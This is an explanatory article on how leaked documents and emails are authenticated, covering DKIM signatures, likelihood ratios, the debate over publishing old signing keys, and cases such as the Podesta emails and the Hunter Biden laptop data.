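# How leaked corporate documents and emails are authenticated, and how far the methods work for records from AI companies

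## What it means to authenticate a leaked document

Authenticating a leaked document means finding out whether the person or organisation whose name is on it really made it, and whether anyone has changed it since. Newspapers do this before they publish a leak, and courts and official inquiries do it before they rely on one. The methods range from a mathematical check on an email to a phone call to a former employee. Checking whether the contents are true is a separate job. Barton Gellman, who reported on the files Edward Snowden took from the US National Security Agency, explained in a 2014 Frontline interview, *Barton Gellman*, that he had to establish first that a document was neither invented nor altered, and then that its contents were right, because genuine documents can contain mistakes.

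### Authentic, accurate, complete

A document is *authentic* if the person or organisation it is attributed to made it and nobody has altered it since. It is *accurate* if its contents are true. It is *complete* if nothing is missing that would change its meaning. Its *provenance* is where it came from and who has held it since.

For leaks, it is more useful to consider separately whether a document is complete and whether it is unaltered, since a leaker can leave out half a file without changing the rest. Archivists group the two together. The Digital Preservation Coalition, which advises institutions on keeping digital files, follows the records-management standard ISO 15489 in defining integrity as being "complete and unaltered".

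A document can have some of these properties without the others, as an invented example shows. A newspaper receives a one-page memo from a maker of electric heaters. The memo is dated 4 March, has the head of safety's name on it, and says that 12 of 400 heaters overheated in testing.

The head of safety may have written the memo but given the wrong number, because the technician who supplied it misread his own sheet and the true figure was 21. The memo is then authentic but inaccurate. Or an engineer who watched the tests but could not get hold of the memo may have typed one herself and put her boss's name on it. That document is a forgery, even though every figure in it is right, and if the newspaper prints it and the forgery is exposed, readers will probably stop believing the true story as well. The memo may also be authentic and accurate but incomplete, because the leak left out a second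 page in which the head of safety explained that all 12 heaters came from one batch and that the company had scrapped it.

Provenance also doesn't determine whether a document is authentic. A memo that arrives in an unmarked envelope may be authentic even though it has almost no provenance. If a reporter traces a memo through each person who had it, back to a shared folder inside the company, it may still be a fake that an employee planted there.

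Inside an organisation, people normally judge whether a record is authentic mainly by its provenance. According to InterPARES, an international research project on electronic records, archivists and courts presume a record authentic if its maker relies on it in the ordinary course of business, though electronic records need further evidence of identity and integrity. Most of this evidence is missing for a leaked file. The archival scholar Duranti (2001) points out in *Concepts, Principles, and Methods for the Management of Electronic Records* that audit trails and similar controls help to detect tampering only while a record stays in the system that produced it. They don't track changes to a copy on a memory stick. A leak also very rarely comes with a chain of custody, the record kept for a police exhibit of everyone who held it and what they did to it.

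### Inventing, altering and leaving out

A forger can invent a document, alter a real one, or select from real ones and omit the rest. Different checks catch each of these, and some that are decisive against one are useless against another.

In January 2026, Casey Newton, founder of the technology newsletter Platformer, received a fake leaked document. An anonymous Reddit poster had accused an unnamed food delivery app of giving its drivers a "desperation score" and offering worse-paid jobs to those who scored high. When Newton asked for proof, the poster sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and an 18-page technical paper, watermarked "Confidential" and full of charts and formulas. Newton admits in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* that the paper fooled him at first. Then he ran the badge through Google's Gemini, which can detect the hidden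 watermark in images made by Google's own AI, and it found the watermark. A former engineer at a ridesharing company told him that such firms write up experiments in narrowly focused documents and do not put plans for exploiting drivers and evading regulators in writing. The poster could not suggest a single colleague for Newton to talk to, and broke off contact when asked for his name.

An invented document has no original, so nobody else has a copy in their files and no colleague remembers receiving it. The best checks therefore use evidence from outside the document, by asking people who would have known of it and comparing it with documents already known to be genuine.

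Altering a real document takes less work, and the result survives many of the same checks. In October 2016 hackers stole the emails of the journalist David Satter, and CyberBerkut, a self-described pro-Russian hacktivist group, published a doctored version of a report he had written. Citizen Lab's *Tainted Leaks* (2017) reconstructed the changes. Satter's original listed 14 articles by Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government. The doctored version listed 24 and removed or changed mentions of Radio Liberty throughout, so that a list of one broadcaster's output looked like a secret programme to pay for attacks on the Russian government. Almost all the added articles existed, so a reporter who looked them up would have found them, and one who knew Satter's writing would have recognised most of the prose.

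The researchers caught the changes because Satter gave them the original. A second copy from an independent holder is the surest check against alteration, but a hash or digital signature made before the change can also reveal it. Without any of these, a reader has to hope that the forger made a mistake. For example, whoever inserted a false row in a budget stolen from the Open Society Foundations, a grant-making organisation, typed a dollar amount in the column for the approval date.

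CyberBerkut also posted several of Satter's documents with no visible changes. Citizen Lab calls this mixture a *tainted leak*, in which genuine items lend credibility to forged or altered ones. If a reporter authenticates five files out of a hundred, how far that result applies to the other 95 depends on whether the forger could have guessed which five the reporter would pick.

Nearly every check on a document itself can miss omissions. Each page is genuine, so signatures verify, metadata agrees and the author confirms having written it. A trace of the missing part may reveal the omission, such as a reply to a message that is not in the set, a reference to an absent appendix, or a jump in the numbering. Even then, the cause can remain unclear. In 1996 a Canadian commission of inquiry asked for the message logs of the country's military operations centre and found empty entries and missing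 and duplicate serial numbers. Duranti recounts that investigators found no evidence of tampering but could not rule it out. The centre had no standard procedures for the log and no audits, its security was ineffective, and staff tended to bypass the awkward system, so accidental gaps were hard to distinguish from deliberate ones.

### Hashes, signatures and metadata

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single character, such as the 12 in the heater memo to a 13, gives a completely different one. Two people who each hold a copy can compare hashes over the phone to learn whether the copies match, without either handing over the file. A hash alone doesn't show where a file came from, since a forger can compute one for a forgery. It becomes useful when someone trustworthy recorded the original's hash earlier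 or holds another copy of the original.

A *digital signature* ties a file to whoever controls a particular key. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching public one. A program computes the file's hash and uses the secret key to turn it into a code, which anyone with the public key can check against the file. Duranti prefers to call it a seal, because it is meant to show a finished record's origin and reveal later changes. A successful check shows that someone with access to the secret key signed this exact content, but that person could have stolen the key, and the content could still be false. Companies seldom sign internal memos this way, but many mail servers automatically sign the email they send, under a standard called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail).

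*Metadata* is data about a file, separate from its content, such as the author's name, the times it was created and saved, the software and the format. An electronic record may carry several dates, including the one its author typed and the times it was sent and filed. A forger who thinks only about the typed date can leave the others in conflict with it. But anyone can edit most metadata with ordinary software, and innocent copying or conversion also changes it. Screenshots discard it, so when CyberBerkut published Satter's report as screen captures, nobody could inspect the altered file's metadata.

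### How much a passed check is worth

Suppose an expert reports that the heater memo is "consistent with" the company's house style. This is weak evidence that the memo is genuine, because a forger with one real memo to copy from could also match the style. Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), in *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science*, a primer for lawyers, give the example of gunshot residue on a suspect's hands. They argue that calling the residue consistent with his having fired a gun is useless until someone also asks how probable the residue would be if he had merely stood near the shooting.

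The *likelihood ratio* expresses this comparison as a number. It is the probability of a finding if the document is genuine, divided by the probability of the same finding if the document is forged. A finding with a ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence. A company's denial often has a ratio close to 1, because a company would deny a false accusation and might well deny a true one. For example, Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026) reports that DoorDash publicly denied that the Reddit post described how it operates.

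To use the ratio, one starts from the odds before the check and multiplies:

odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

Say that a reporter, knowing only how the leak arrived, gives odds of 1 to 4 that it is genuine, which is a probability of 20%. She then applies a check that 90% of genuine documents and 9% of forged ones pass. The ratio is 90 ÷ 9 = 10, so a pass turns odds of 1 to 4 into 10 to 4, or 71%. If forgers have become better and 45% of forgeries now pass, the ratio falls to 2, and the same pass leaves her at 2 to 4, or 33%. Counting out 500 such leaks, 100 genuine and 400 forged, gives the same answers:

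| Share of forgeries that pass | Genuine documents that pass | Forged documents that pass | Chance that a passing document is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 90 | 36 | 90 of 126, or 71% |
| 45% | 90 | 180 | 90 of 270, or 33% |

Genuine documents pass the check equally often in both rows, but the check becomes nearly worthless because forgers have become better at passing it. Length and technical detail seem to have lost their value as evidence in a similar way. Newton writes that for most of his career, an 18-page technical paper would have looked highly credible because few hoaxers would have taken the trouble to write one. AI can now produce one in minutes.

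Failing a check can be stronger evidence than passing it. In the first row, 10 genuine documents and 364 forged ones fail, so a document that fails has a less than 3% chance of being genuine.

All these percentages are made up for the example, and nobody has good figures for real leaks because successful forgeries are never counted. Forensic scientists and courts have long disagreed about how to use likelihood ratios when the data are poor. Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, in *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*, an introduction to a new international standard, call the ratio the logically correct framework for interpreting evidence. English judges have been warier. In a 2010 appeal, the court quashed a murder conviction because it did not trust the numbers behind an expert's ratio for a shoe print, a case covered in the Council of the Inns of Court and Royal Statistical Society's *RSS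 Guide to Statistics and Probability for Advocates* (2019). Champod and colleagues allow experts to draw on experience where statistics are lacking, provided that they disclose it. For a newsroom, the ratio is probably useful mainly as a reminder to ask how many forgeries would have passed, even when the answer is a guess.

It also guards against counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the heater memo passes a second check that also has a ratio of 10 on its own. If the two checks are unrelated, the ratios multiply to 100 and the probability rises to 96%. But if one check is on the letterhead and the other on the typeface, a forger who copied a real memo gets both right. Of the 36 forgeries that passed the first check, perhaps 24 pass the second, compared with about three if the checks were unrelated. If 81 of the 90 genuine memos also pass it, the probability is 81 out of 105, or 77%, only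 slightly higher than the 71% after the first check. The second check's ratio has to be measured among documents that passed the first, where it is only 1.35.

This mistake did great damage at the 1999 trial of Sally Clark, an English solicitor accused of murdering two of her sons. A paediatrician squared the chance of one sudden infant death in a family like hers to get a chance of 1 in 73 million for two. That calculation is valid only if the deaths were unrelated, and genetic or environmental factors could have affected both children.

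When checks on a leaked document share a source, that source is usually the leaker. The 18-page paper Newton received supported every accusation in the Reddit post, but the same man had supplied both, so their agreement was almost no evidence for either. *Corroboration* in the strict sense has to come from a source that depends on neither the document nor the leaker.

### Records from AI companies

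An alleged internal record of an AI company may be an email, which can carry a server's signature; an export from a workplace chat system, which is often just a text file of names, times and messages; or a policy document, which has the metadata of an ordinary office file. Two other types are specific to AI companies. A *training log* records the progress of an AI training run, including the step reached, the loss (a measure of the model's error), the speed, and any failures and restarts. A *cluster configuration* is the set of files that describe a computing cluster's chips, network and job settings. Both are usually unsigned plain text, so anyone can write one. The difficulty for a forger is making the speed, chip count and elapsed hours agree with one another over thousands of lines.

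## How email signatures work and what they prove

Engineers designed DKIM, the standard under which mail servers sign email, to fight spam. When a message appears to come from a bank, the receiving server has to check only once, on delivery, whether the bank's own servers sent it. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011), the text of the standard, states that archiving messages is not a design goal. The ability to check a stolen email years later is a by-product, and this causes many of the difficulties described below.

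### Signing and checking a message

Before a message leaves the company, the sending server does four things:

1. It makes a normalised copy of the message to work from. Mail systems sometimes change spacing or re-wrap lines on the way, and a strict hash would treat that as tampering. Under the "relaxed" setting the server shrinks every run of spaces to one and puts header names in lower case. Under "simple" it changes almost nothing.
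2. It hashes the body, including any attachments, and writes the result in a new header line after the label bh=.
3. It chooses which other header lines to protect, such as From, Date and Subject, and lists their names after h=. It then hashes those lines together with the new line, which already contains the body hash.
4. It signs this second hash with its secret key and writes the signature after b=. The same line names the signing domain (d=) and the key (s=, the *selector*).

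The checker uses the domain and selector to find the public key in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of domains. She then repeats the hashing and uses the key to check the result against the signature.

Suppose the head of safety at the invented heater company emails her result to a supplier. In simplified form, the message is:

```
From: safety@heaters.example
To: parts@supplier.example
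Subject: Test results
Date: 4 March
DKIM-Signature: d=heaters.example; s=spring;
    h=from:to:subject:date; bh=41; b=14

12 of 400 heaters overheated.
```

The checker looks up the public key at spring._domainkey.heaters.example. Suppose it consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and the matching secret key is 7. Suppose also that the body hashes to 41 and the header lines hash to 5. To sign the email, the server raised 5 to the power of 7 to get 78,125, divided that by 33 and kept the remainder, 14, as the signature. The checker cubes 14 to get 2,744, divides that by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash she computed from the headers. Real RSA signatures, the usual type, use the same arithmetic with numbers hundreds of digits long.

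Suppose a forger changes 12 to 21, so that the body hashes to 77. The checker compares this with bh=41, and the check fails. The forger can replace the 41 with 77, but the server signed that line with the other headers, so the header hash changes too, say to 8. The old signature still gives 5, not 8, so the check now fails at the last step. The signature 2 would fit, because 2 cubed is 8, but with a key of realistic size the forger would need the secret key to find a matching signature.

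| What the forger does | Body hash | Signature on the headers |
|---|---|---|
| Changes 12 to 21 | Fails | Passes |
| Changes 12 to 21 and updates bh= | Passes | Fails |
| Does both and signs with his own key, leaving d=heaters.example | Passes | Fails, because the checker fetches the company's key |
| Does all that and puts his own domain after d= | Passes | Passes, but as his domain's signature |

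In the first row, the signature on the headers still verifies, so the company's server did sign a message with this sender, date and subject, but its body differed from the one in the file. An investigator can then test guesses about the original body. If she tries every number from 0 to 400 in place of the 21, only the number 12 will produce the right hash, provided that the forger changed nothing else and the hash is a real one rather than the two-digit one in this example.

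### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the body and the header lines listed after h= were signed with the domain's secret key, and that neither has changed since, apart from spacing that normalisation ignores. The company's mail server normally does the signing. For a leaked email, the signature is very strong evidence that the signed content is unaltered, including any attachments. If the head of safety had attached the full test report to her message, the signature would cover every byte of the report.

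A DKIM signature doesn't prove who wrote a message. An assistant or an intruder with the account holder's password may have written it. The signature belongs to the domain, and the standard does not require the signer's identity to match the author's. Whether one employee could send signed mail under a colleague's address therefore depends on how the company has set up its server. Crocker and colleagues write that DKIM is not meant as strong cryptographic proof of authorship or contents, and they refer readers who need such proof to other systems, such as OpenPGP.

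A valid signature also doesn't prove that the message is true. An employee can email an invented accusation from his work account to an outside address, and the company's server will sign it. Backdating the message is harder. The sender's mail program usually sets the Date line, so he can fake it, but many servers also record the time of signing (t=), which can't be changed without invalidating the signature. If the company used the signing key for only a few months, the key also gives a rough date.

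Each signature covers only one message, so signatures don't reveal whether other emails are missing. When a signed reply quotes an earlier message, the signature shows that the reply contained the quoted words, but the person replying could have edited them before sending.

### Parts of the message the signature may not cover

From is the only header line that the standard requires a server to sign. Signing the Subject and Date is strongly advised but optional, and if the Subject is unsigned, anyone can replace it without breaking the signature. Servers normally don't sign the Received lines, which record the message's route and the time at each stop, because each server on the way adds another. A forger can therefore edit the recorded route of a genuine signed message. A forger can also add a second From line. Some mail programs display only the first one they find, and the signature doesn't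 necessarily cover both. A careful signer lists "from" twice after h=, so that adding another From line breaks the signature.

The l= option is more dangerous. It limits the signature to a set number of bytes from the start of the body, so that a mailing list can add a footer without invalidating the signature. Anyone else can add text there too, and by manipulating the message's formatting they can make the added text hide the original entirely. With l=0, the signature covers none of the body. Crocker and colleagues warn signers to be extremely wary of the option, and it seems to be rare in practice. Still, an expert who reports that a leaked email "passes DKIM" should also report what h= contained and whether the signature used l=.

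Many email files also contain an Authentication-Results line with the words "dkim=pass", which the receiving server adds when the email's DKIM signature passes its check. A forger can type this line into a file, so anyone authenticating a leaked email has to verify the signature again.

### Whose signature it is

In the last row of the table, the forger produced a valid signature by putting his own domain after d=. Checking *alignment*, meaning whether the signing domain matches the domain in the visible From address, exposes this forgery. Mail providers do this under DMARC, a companion standard that lets a domain's owner publish instructions for handling mail that fails.

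A genuine email can lack alignment simply because the company never set up DKIM for its own domain. Postbox Services (2026), in a guide for businesses that get their email from Google, explains that Google signs these companies' mail with a domain of its own, which starts with the customer's name and ends in gappssmtp.com. The signature verifies but can never align. It still helps authenticate a leak because it shows that Google's servers handled the message for an account set up under that name, though it is weaker evidence than the company's own signature would be.

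Mailing lists cause a similar problem. A list that adds a footer or puts its name in the subject line breaks the author's signature, and it may then sign the altered message itself. A valid signature from the list shows what the list sent, but how closely that matches what the author wrote depends on the list.

ARC (Authenticated Received Chain) was meant to preserve the evidence through such changes. A forwarding server checks the original signature before altering anything, records the result, and signs the record along with the message. Anyone who reads the record later has to trust that the forwarder did the check honestly. *KeyForge* (Specter, Park and Green, 2019) called ARC experimental and largely unimplemented, and *DKIM2 Best Practices* (Herr, 2026) cites a draft on concluding the experiment from the engineers who maintain email standards. ARC may occasionally help authenticate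 a message that went through a mailing list, but an investigator can't count on finding it.

### Failed and missing signatures

A failed signature doesn't show that a message is a forgery. Virus scanners remove attachments, and older mail systems convert accented characters to another encoding. Either change produces the same error as a falsified number. The domain's owner may also have withdrawn the public key, which makes the signature impossible to check. Crocker and colleagues say mail servers should treat a message with a broken signature like one with no signature, and note that there is no general way to find out whether an invalid signature was ever valid.

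A message can also lose its signature or never have one. DKIM is optional, and the 2021 version of *KeyForge* notes that receiving servers often drop the DKIM lines when they deliver a message to the user. A copy from the sender's Sent folder usually lacks a signature because the mail program saved it before the server signed the message.

A failed signature check has a low likelihood ratio, and so is weak evidence of forgery, when genuine messages from the same source often fail too. It is stronger evidence when the leak includes similar messages that can be compared. If 300 messages from one mailbox verify and the only incriminating one fails at the body hash, the investigator has good reason to suspect that message, though she should first look for an ordinary cause, such as a mailing-list footer that only this message has.

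Printouts, PDFs and screenshots can't be used to check an email's signature. The hash depends on the exact bytes of the message as it travelled, including the encoding of its attachments, and these copies don't preserve them. Most mail programs also hide the line that contains the signature. Retyping the message doesn't help, because one misplaced line break can change the hash. If a source forwards an email to a reporter in the ordinary way, the reporter receives a new message signed by the source's own server, with the original included only as quoted text. The reporter needs the original as a raw file, which the source can save from most mail programs and send as an attachment.

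### Old, weak and stolen keys

Checking a 2015 email in 2026 requires the public key from 2015. Mail administrators are supposed to replace, or *rotate*, their keys from time to time, and they can remove an old key from the DNS once the last messages signed with it have arrived. Removing the key doesn't invalidate the signature, but the key is then no longer available from its official source.

Private collectors fill the gap by gathering these keys, and one project's post, *The DKIM Public Key Archive*, puts its collection at a million. Collecting them is slow because the DNS doesn't offer a list of all the keys under a domain. A collector has to know or guess each selector, and usually finds it in the headers of an email that someone already has. Gmail's selectors are dates, such as 20230601 for a key introduced on 1 June 2023, while Outlook's are usually selector1 or selector2.

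If a forger could get his own key into an archive under the heater company's name, his forged emails would pass verification. The best protection is to find the same key in two independent archives, or to check that it verifies an old message whose authenticity nobody disputes.

The length of the key also matters, because anyone who can factor the public number can find the secret key. In the toy example, the public number 33 is 3 × 11. Subtracting 1 from each factor and multiplying the results gives 2 × 10 = 20. The secret key is the number that, multiplied by the public 3, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. It is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. A real key is secure because its public number is so large that the factors are hard to find.

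In 2012 the security researcher Zachary Harris pointed out that Google and several other companies were signing emails with keys of only 512 bits, about 155 digits. Matthew Green (2020) recounts in *Ok Google* that Harris showed such keys could be cracked within hours on rented computers, and used them to forge emails from Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Google and others quickly moved to 1,024 or 2,048 bits. The standard already required at least 1,024 bits for long-lived keys, but it also required software that checks signatures to accept those made with 512-bit keys.

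A forger can crack a 512-bit key today and use it to sign a message dated 2011, so a valid signature from such a key proves almost nothing, even if nobody had cracked the key at the time. Anyone checking old mail should look at the key's length before the result of the signature check.

A forger may also have stolen the key. How likely that is depends on how the mail got out. Someone who tricks an employee into giving up a Gmail password gets the mailbox but not the signing key, which is on Google's servers. Someone who breaks into a company's own mail server may find the key there too, and could then alter the stolen mail and sign it again. An administrator who leaks mail may already have the key. Green raises the possibility that attackers have already taken some of Google's old keys, because a company is unlikely to give its strongest protection to keys made for a spam filter, but he gives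 no evidence that this has happened.

The risk that a forger has the signing key limits how strongly a valid signature can support a message's authenticity. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of genuine messages in a leak still verify and that one forger in 1,000 has the key. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900, so a valid signature raises the odds that a message is genuine from 1 to 4 to 225 to 1, a probability of more than 99%. If the thieves came in through the mail server and one forger in 10 has the key, the ratio is 9, and the probability for the same message rises to only 69%.

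### The dispute over deniability

Some cryptographers think DKIM makes stolen email too easy to authenticate. Green, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, argued in 2020 that Google should replace its signing keys every few weeks and publish the old *secret* keys. Anyone could then forge an old Gmail message with a valid signature, so a valid signature on a stolen message would be worthless as evidence. In the example above, every competent forger would pass the check, the ratio would fall to about 0.9, and a pass would barely change the odds.

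He argues that mail arrives within minutes or hours, so the guarantee needs to last a few days at most. After that, it mainly helps people who steal mail. A thief with no reputation can prove to any buyer, newspaper or blackmail victim that the emails are real, which makes theft more worthwhile. Providers gave their customers this feature without asking, and customers who want to sign their messages permanently can use other tools. Jon Callas, who helped create DKIM, has also called the effect an unintended flaw.

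One technical objection is that publishing a key does not weaken the evidence for mail that someone had already copied and published. A patient thief, or a recipient, could also register a hash of each message with a public timestamping service as it arrives, and later prove that the signed message existed before the key became public. Green accepts this but thinks it matters little, because the common case is a thief who breaks in today and finds years of old mail.

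The other objection is that the public benefits when reporters can authenticate the emails of powerful people, as news organisations have done several times using DKIM. Green replies that the cases so far have involved people whom many were glad to see exposed, and that a mechanism that rewards theft will eventually be used against everyone else. Specter and colleagues add that reporters could still confirm a few important messages by other means, as they did with handwritten letters. Reporters would lose easy, automatic proof for a whole mailbox.

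That reply is fairly convincing for a leak with a few crucial messages and people willing to talk about them. It works less well for a tainted leak of thousands of messages, because nobody can call people about each one. Deniability also hurts victims of forgery. Today, if a hacker steals and doctors someone's email, the victim can produce the original with its valid signature, and the doctored version will fail the check. If everyone had the old key, the hacker could sign the doctored version too, and both would pass. So the dispute depends partly on whether the theft of real mail is a greater danger than the invention of false mail, and on how well reporters can authenticate emails without signatures.

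Frequent rotation is also awkward because changing a DNS record is often manual work, a mistake can stop an organisation's mail from getting through, and other servers may keep the old record for some time. Specter, Park and Green therefore designed two replacements for DKIM's signatures that leave the public key in place.

In KeyForge, the server has one long-term public key and a tree of short-lived secret keys. The tree might have a branch for each month, smaller branches for each day, and a separate key for every 15 minutes. The server signs with the key for the current period and publishes that key once the mail has had time to arrive. Each branch's key generates all the keys beneath it, so the server can expire a whole month's keys by publishing one key. In the paper's tests, KeyForge signed faster than DKIM with a 2,048-bit key and added 42% less data to each message.

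TimeForge replaces the signature with a proof that either the sender signed the message or the proof's maker holds an official timestamp from after a set deadline. The proof doesn't reveal which. Before the deadline, nobody can have such a timestamp, so the sender must have signed. Afterwards, anyone can get one and use it to make a proof, so the proof no longer shows that the sender signed.

Neither design stops a thief who is still inside the mailbox and publishes each message as it arrives. If a message on its own can convince its recipient, the thief can use it to convince others. The KeyForge paper proposes an extended version in which recipients can ask a server for forged messages addressed to themselves. Anyone with access to a mailbox could then have obtained fakes, so mail the thief claims to have intercepted is less credible. The extension adds a good deal of traffic and complexity,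 and the paper treats plain KeyForge as the realistic proposal.

Six years after Green's appeal, the idea has mostly caught on with individuals who run their own mail servers. In *DKIM* (2023), diziet released a free tool that rotates keys and publishes the old ones, and another domain owner describes in *dkim privates* a script that has done so every day for about three years. Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin supported the practice in a DKIM mailing list discussion, *DKIM key rotation best practice* (2020). Google and Microsoft don't appear to have adopted it. Google's *Set up DKIM* has business customers generate a key of 1,024 or 2,048 bits, and Herr's draft advice on rotating keys doesn't mention publishing the old ones. An investigator in 2026 can therefore still use old signatures on mail from the large providers, but for a small domain she should check whether and when the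 owner published the secret key.

A proposed successor to DKIM would make emails harder to deny. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), a draft dated 1 November, proposes that servers sign nearly every header line, the time, and the addresses the message was actually sent from and to. Each server that forwards the message would add its own signature and, if it changed anything, instructions for undoing the change. An investigator could then remove a mailing list's footer and check the author's original text, or confirm that a message was sent to a particular person. However, the draft allows a server to declare that it can't restore the earlier body.

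### Mail that never leaves the company

DKIM is designed to let other organisations' servers verify a message, so it is less useful for the kind of leak that matters most here, a message from one employee to another. The 2011 standard requires only that a server sign a message before it leaves the organisation's control. For DKIM2, Herr tells senders to sign only at the last stop before the message leaves. Under either rule, a message sent within the same system may never reach the server that signs.

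An investigator should expect much purely internal mail to be unsigned, but some company systems may sign everything that passes through them. No one seems to have published a count of the companies that sign internal mail.

Some internal discussions have a signature because a copy was sent outside the company. An employee may have copied in an outside lawyer, a supplier or a private address, and that copy will normally be signed. If the message quotes an internal thread or has an internal document attached, the signature shows that this text left the company in this form on that occasion. It doesn't authenticate the earlier messages in the thread, and if the leaker sent the material to his own private address, it confirms only what he sent.

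The most useful comparison is with an undisputed internal email from the same company and the same months, saved in the same way. If that email has a signature and the leaked one doesn't, the leaker needs to explain why. If neither has one, the missing signature isn't evidence for or against the leaked email, and the investigator needs other evidence.

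## What signature checks found in real email leaks

Since 2016, reporters and security experts have checked the signatures in several prominent email leaks. A valid signature can settle an argument about whether a single message was altered. In large archives, experts could verify only a minority of the messages, and people argued about what the verified messages showed about the rest.

### Checks on a few messages

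In October 2016 WikiLeaks published thousands of emails stolen from the Google account of John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. One appeared to show that Donna Brazile, a senior Democrat, had given the campaign a question about the death penalty the day before a televised debate. Brazile suggested that someone had doctored the email. The security researcher Robert Graham tested it in *Yes, we can validate the Wikileaks emails* (Errata Security, 2016). He opened the raw message in an ordinary mail program with a DKIM add-on, and the signature verified. When he added text at the top, the check failed. He offered one bitcoin, then worth about $600, to anyone who could forge a message that passed. He also copied the campaign's public key into his post so people could still check the mail after the campaign changed its key.

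The campaign's domain, hillaryclinton.com, had signed the message, and Salon (2016) identifies the sender as Jennifer Palmieri, the campaign's communications director. The message was a reply that contained Brazile's text, so the check proved only what Palmieri sent. She could have edited Brazile's words before replying, but she had no obvious reason to, and the hackers could not have changed the text without the campaign's signing key.

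Another Podesta email was authentic but possibly inaccurate. In July 2015 the political consultant Erick Mullen wrote that a man named Glennon kept telling two senators that Clinton had already picked Tim Kaine as her running mate. Kaine later called an email about him "flat-out completely incorrect". Carroll (2016), in *Are the Clinton WikiLeaks emails doctored, or are they authentic?*, reports that Graham verified this email's signature too, which showed that nobody had altered it.

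*Ok Google* points out that WikiLeaks shows the result of the signature check for each Podesta email. WikiLeaks also supplies the raw messages, so anyone can repeat the check. The security consultant Matt Tait told Carroll that the signatures proved many of the emails genuine. Others had no signature, and these were more common among the emails sent to Podesta. When Carroll asked the campaign for evidence that any particular email was fake, it pointed her to news reports about other hacks.

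In 2017 the newsroom ProPublica used a different signature, called ARC, to check forwarded emails from Marc Kasowitz, one of Donald Trump's personal lawyers. His firm's server did not sign its mail, but the recipient used Gmail, and Google had added an ARC signature when the emails arrived. ProPublica's *Authenticating Email Using DKIM and ARC* explains how the newsroom verified that signature. The check proved that the text matched what Gmail had received, so the person who forwarded the emails had not changed it.

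Graham's best-known check came in October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election. The New York Post had published a PDF of an email that it said came from the laptop of Hunter Biden, son of the candidate Joe Biden. In the email, dated April 2015, Vadym Pozharskyi, an adviser to the Ukrainian gas company Burisma, thanked Hunter Biden for an opportunity to meet his father. The PDF did not include the email's signature, so there was nothing to check. In Errata Security's *Yes, we can validate leaked emails* (2020), Graham objected that anyone who could export a PDF could also have exported the raw message, which Gmail would have signed.

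The Daily Caller, a conservative news site, later asked Graham to examine the message, as Lead Stories' *What 'DKIM' Verification Of Hunter Biden Email Proves* (2020) recounts. Google had stopped using the key years earlier, but archived copies existed. The signature was valid, and according to the Washington Examiner's *Cybersecurity expert says Hunter Biden email about former VP meeting Burisma official*, it confirmed the sender, recipient, subject, date and body.

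That was strong evidence for one email, but a copy stolen from either man's mail account would also have passed the check, so the signature didn't show that the message came from a laptop. It also didn't show that Pozharskyi had met Joe Biden, which the Biden campaign denied. And because the people holding the data had chosen which message to hand over, the result provided almost no evidence about the others.

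### The Hunter Biden drive

The Washington Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022) describes an attempt to check a whole collection. In 2021 a conservative researcher who had once worked for Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon gave the newspaper a portable hard drive that supposedly held the laptop's data. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who wants Google to publish its old secret keys, and the security specialist Jake Williams examined it independently. Between them they verified nearly 22,000 of almost 129,000 emails, or about 17%.

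Emails made up less than half of the drive. According to the Post's main article, quoted in Emptywheel's *What that Report Purportedly Authenticating the “Hunter Biden” “Laptop” Really Said*, the drive held 286,000 user files, including photos, videos, documents and chat logs. DKIM covers these only if someone emailed them, and the experts had verified under 8% of all the files.

The two experts could reach no conclusion about most of the rest. Neither found clear evidence of tampering, but people other than Biden had written files to the drive, in some cases long after the FBI took the laptop in December 2019. Repeated handling had also deleted logs and damaged files that would normally help to reveal tampering. "The drive is a mess," Green told the newspaper. Without those logs, the experts might well have missed competent tampering, so finding none was only weak evidence that there had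 been none.

A security company had reported that hackers broke into Burisma, and they could have taken its signing key. Green and Williams still thought the Burisma emails they had verified were probably authentic, and they considered a similar theft from Google much less likely. The 2015 Pozharskyi message came from Gmail, so the break-in at Burisma does not weaken the evidence for it.

To use an email in its reporting, the Post required either a valid signature or confirmation from outside the drive. Swedish government records confirmed emails about office space that Biden had rented. Bank documents obtained by Senate investigators confirmed the substance of other emails, though not their exact wording. The newspaper also checked messages with other recipients.

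A different copy of the laptop data gave a cleaner result later in 2022. CBS News' *Copy of what's believed to be Hunter Biden's laptop data turned over* reports on data provided by the lawyer for the repair-shop owner who had the laptop. The lawyer called it an exact copy of what the shop had given the FBI. Two investigators from Computer Forensics Services found more than 120,000 emails and no sign that anyone had modified or fabricated the data. They also found no files created after April 2019, when the shop's records indicate that Biden left the computer there.

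CBS doesn't mention a signature check. One of the investigators, Sean Lanterman, argued that the volume of personal material would be difficult, if not impossible, to fabricate. This is a good argument against someone having invented the whole collection, but much weaker evidence that any one email is genuine, because altering a single message among many genuine ones takes little work. The copy's main advantage was that it apparently lacked the later additions that had spoiled the Post's drive.

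The FBI had matched the device's number to Hunter Biden's iCloud account, according to Emptywheel's *The Technical Oddities of the FBI's Exploitation of Hunter Biden's Laptop* (2023). Prosecutors used the laptop as evidence at his criminal trial in 2024. The match is evidence that the laptop was his, but it doesn't authenticate every file on a drive that reached the Post through several other people.

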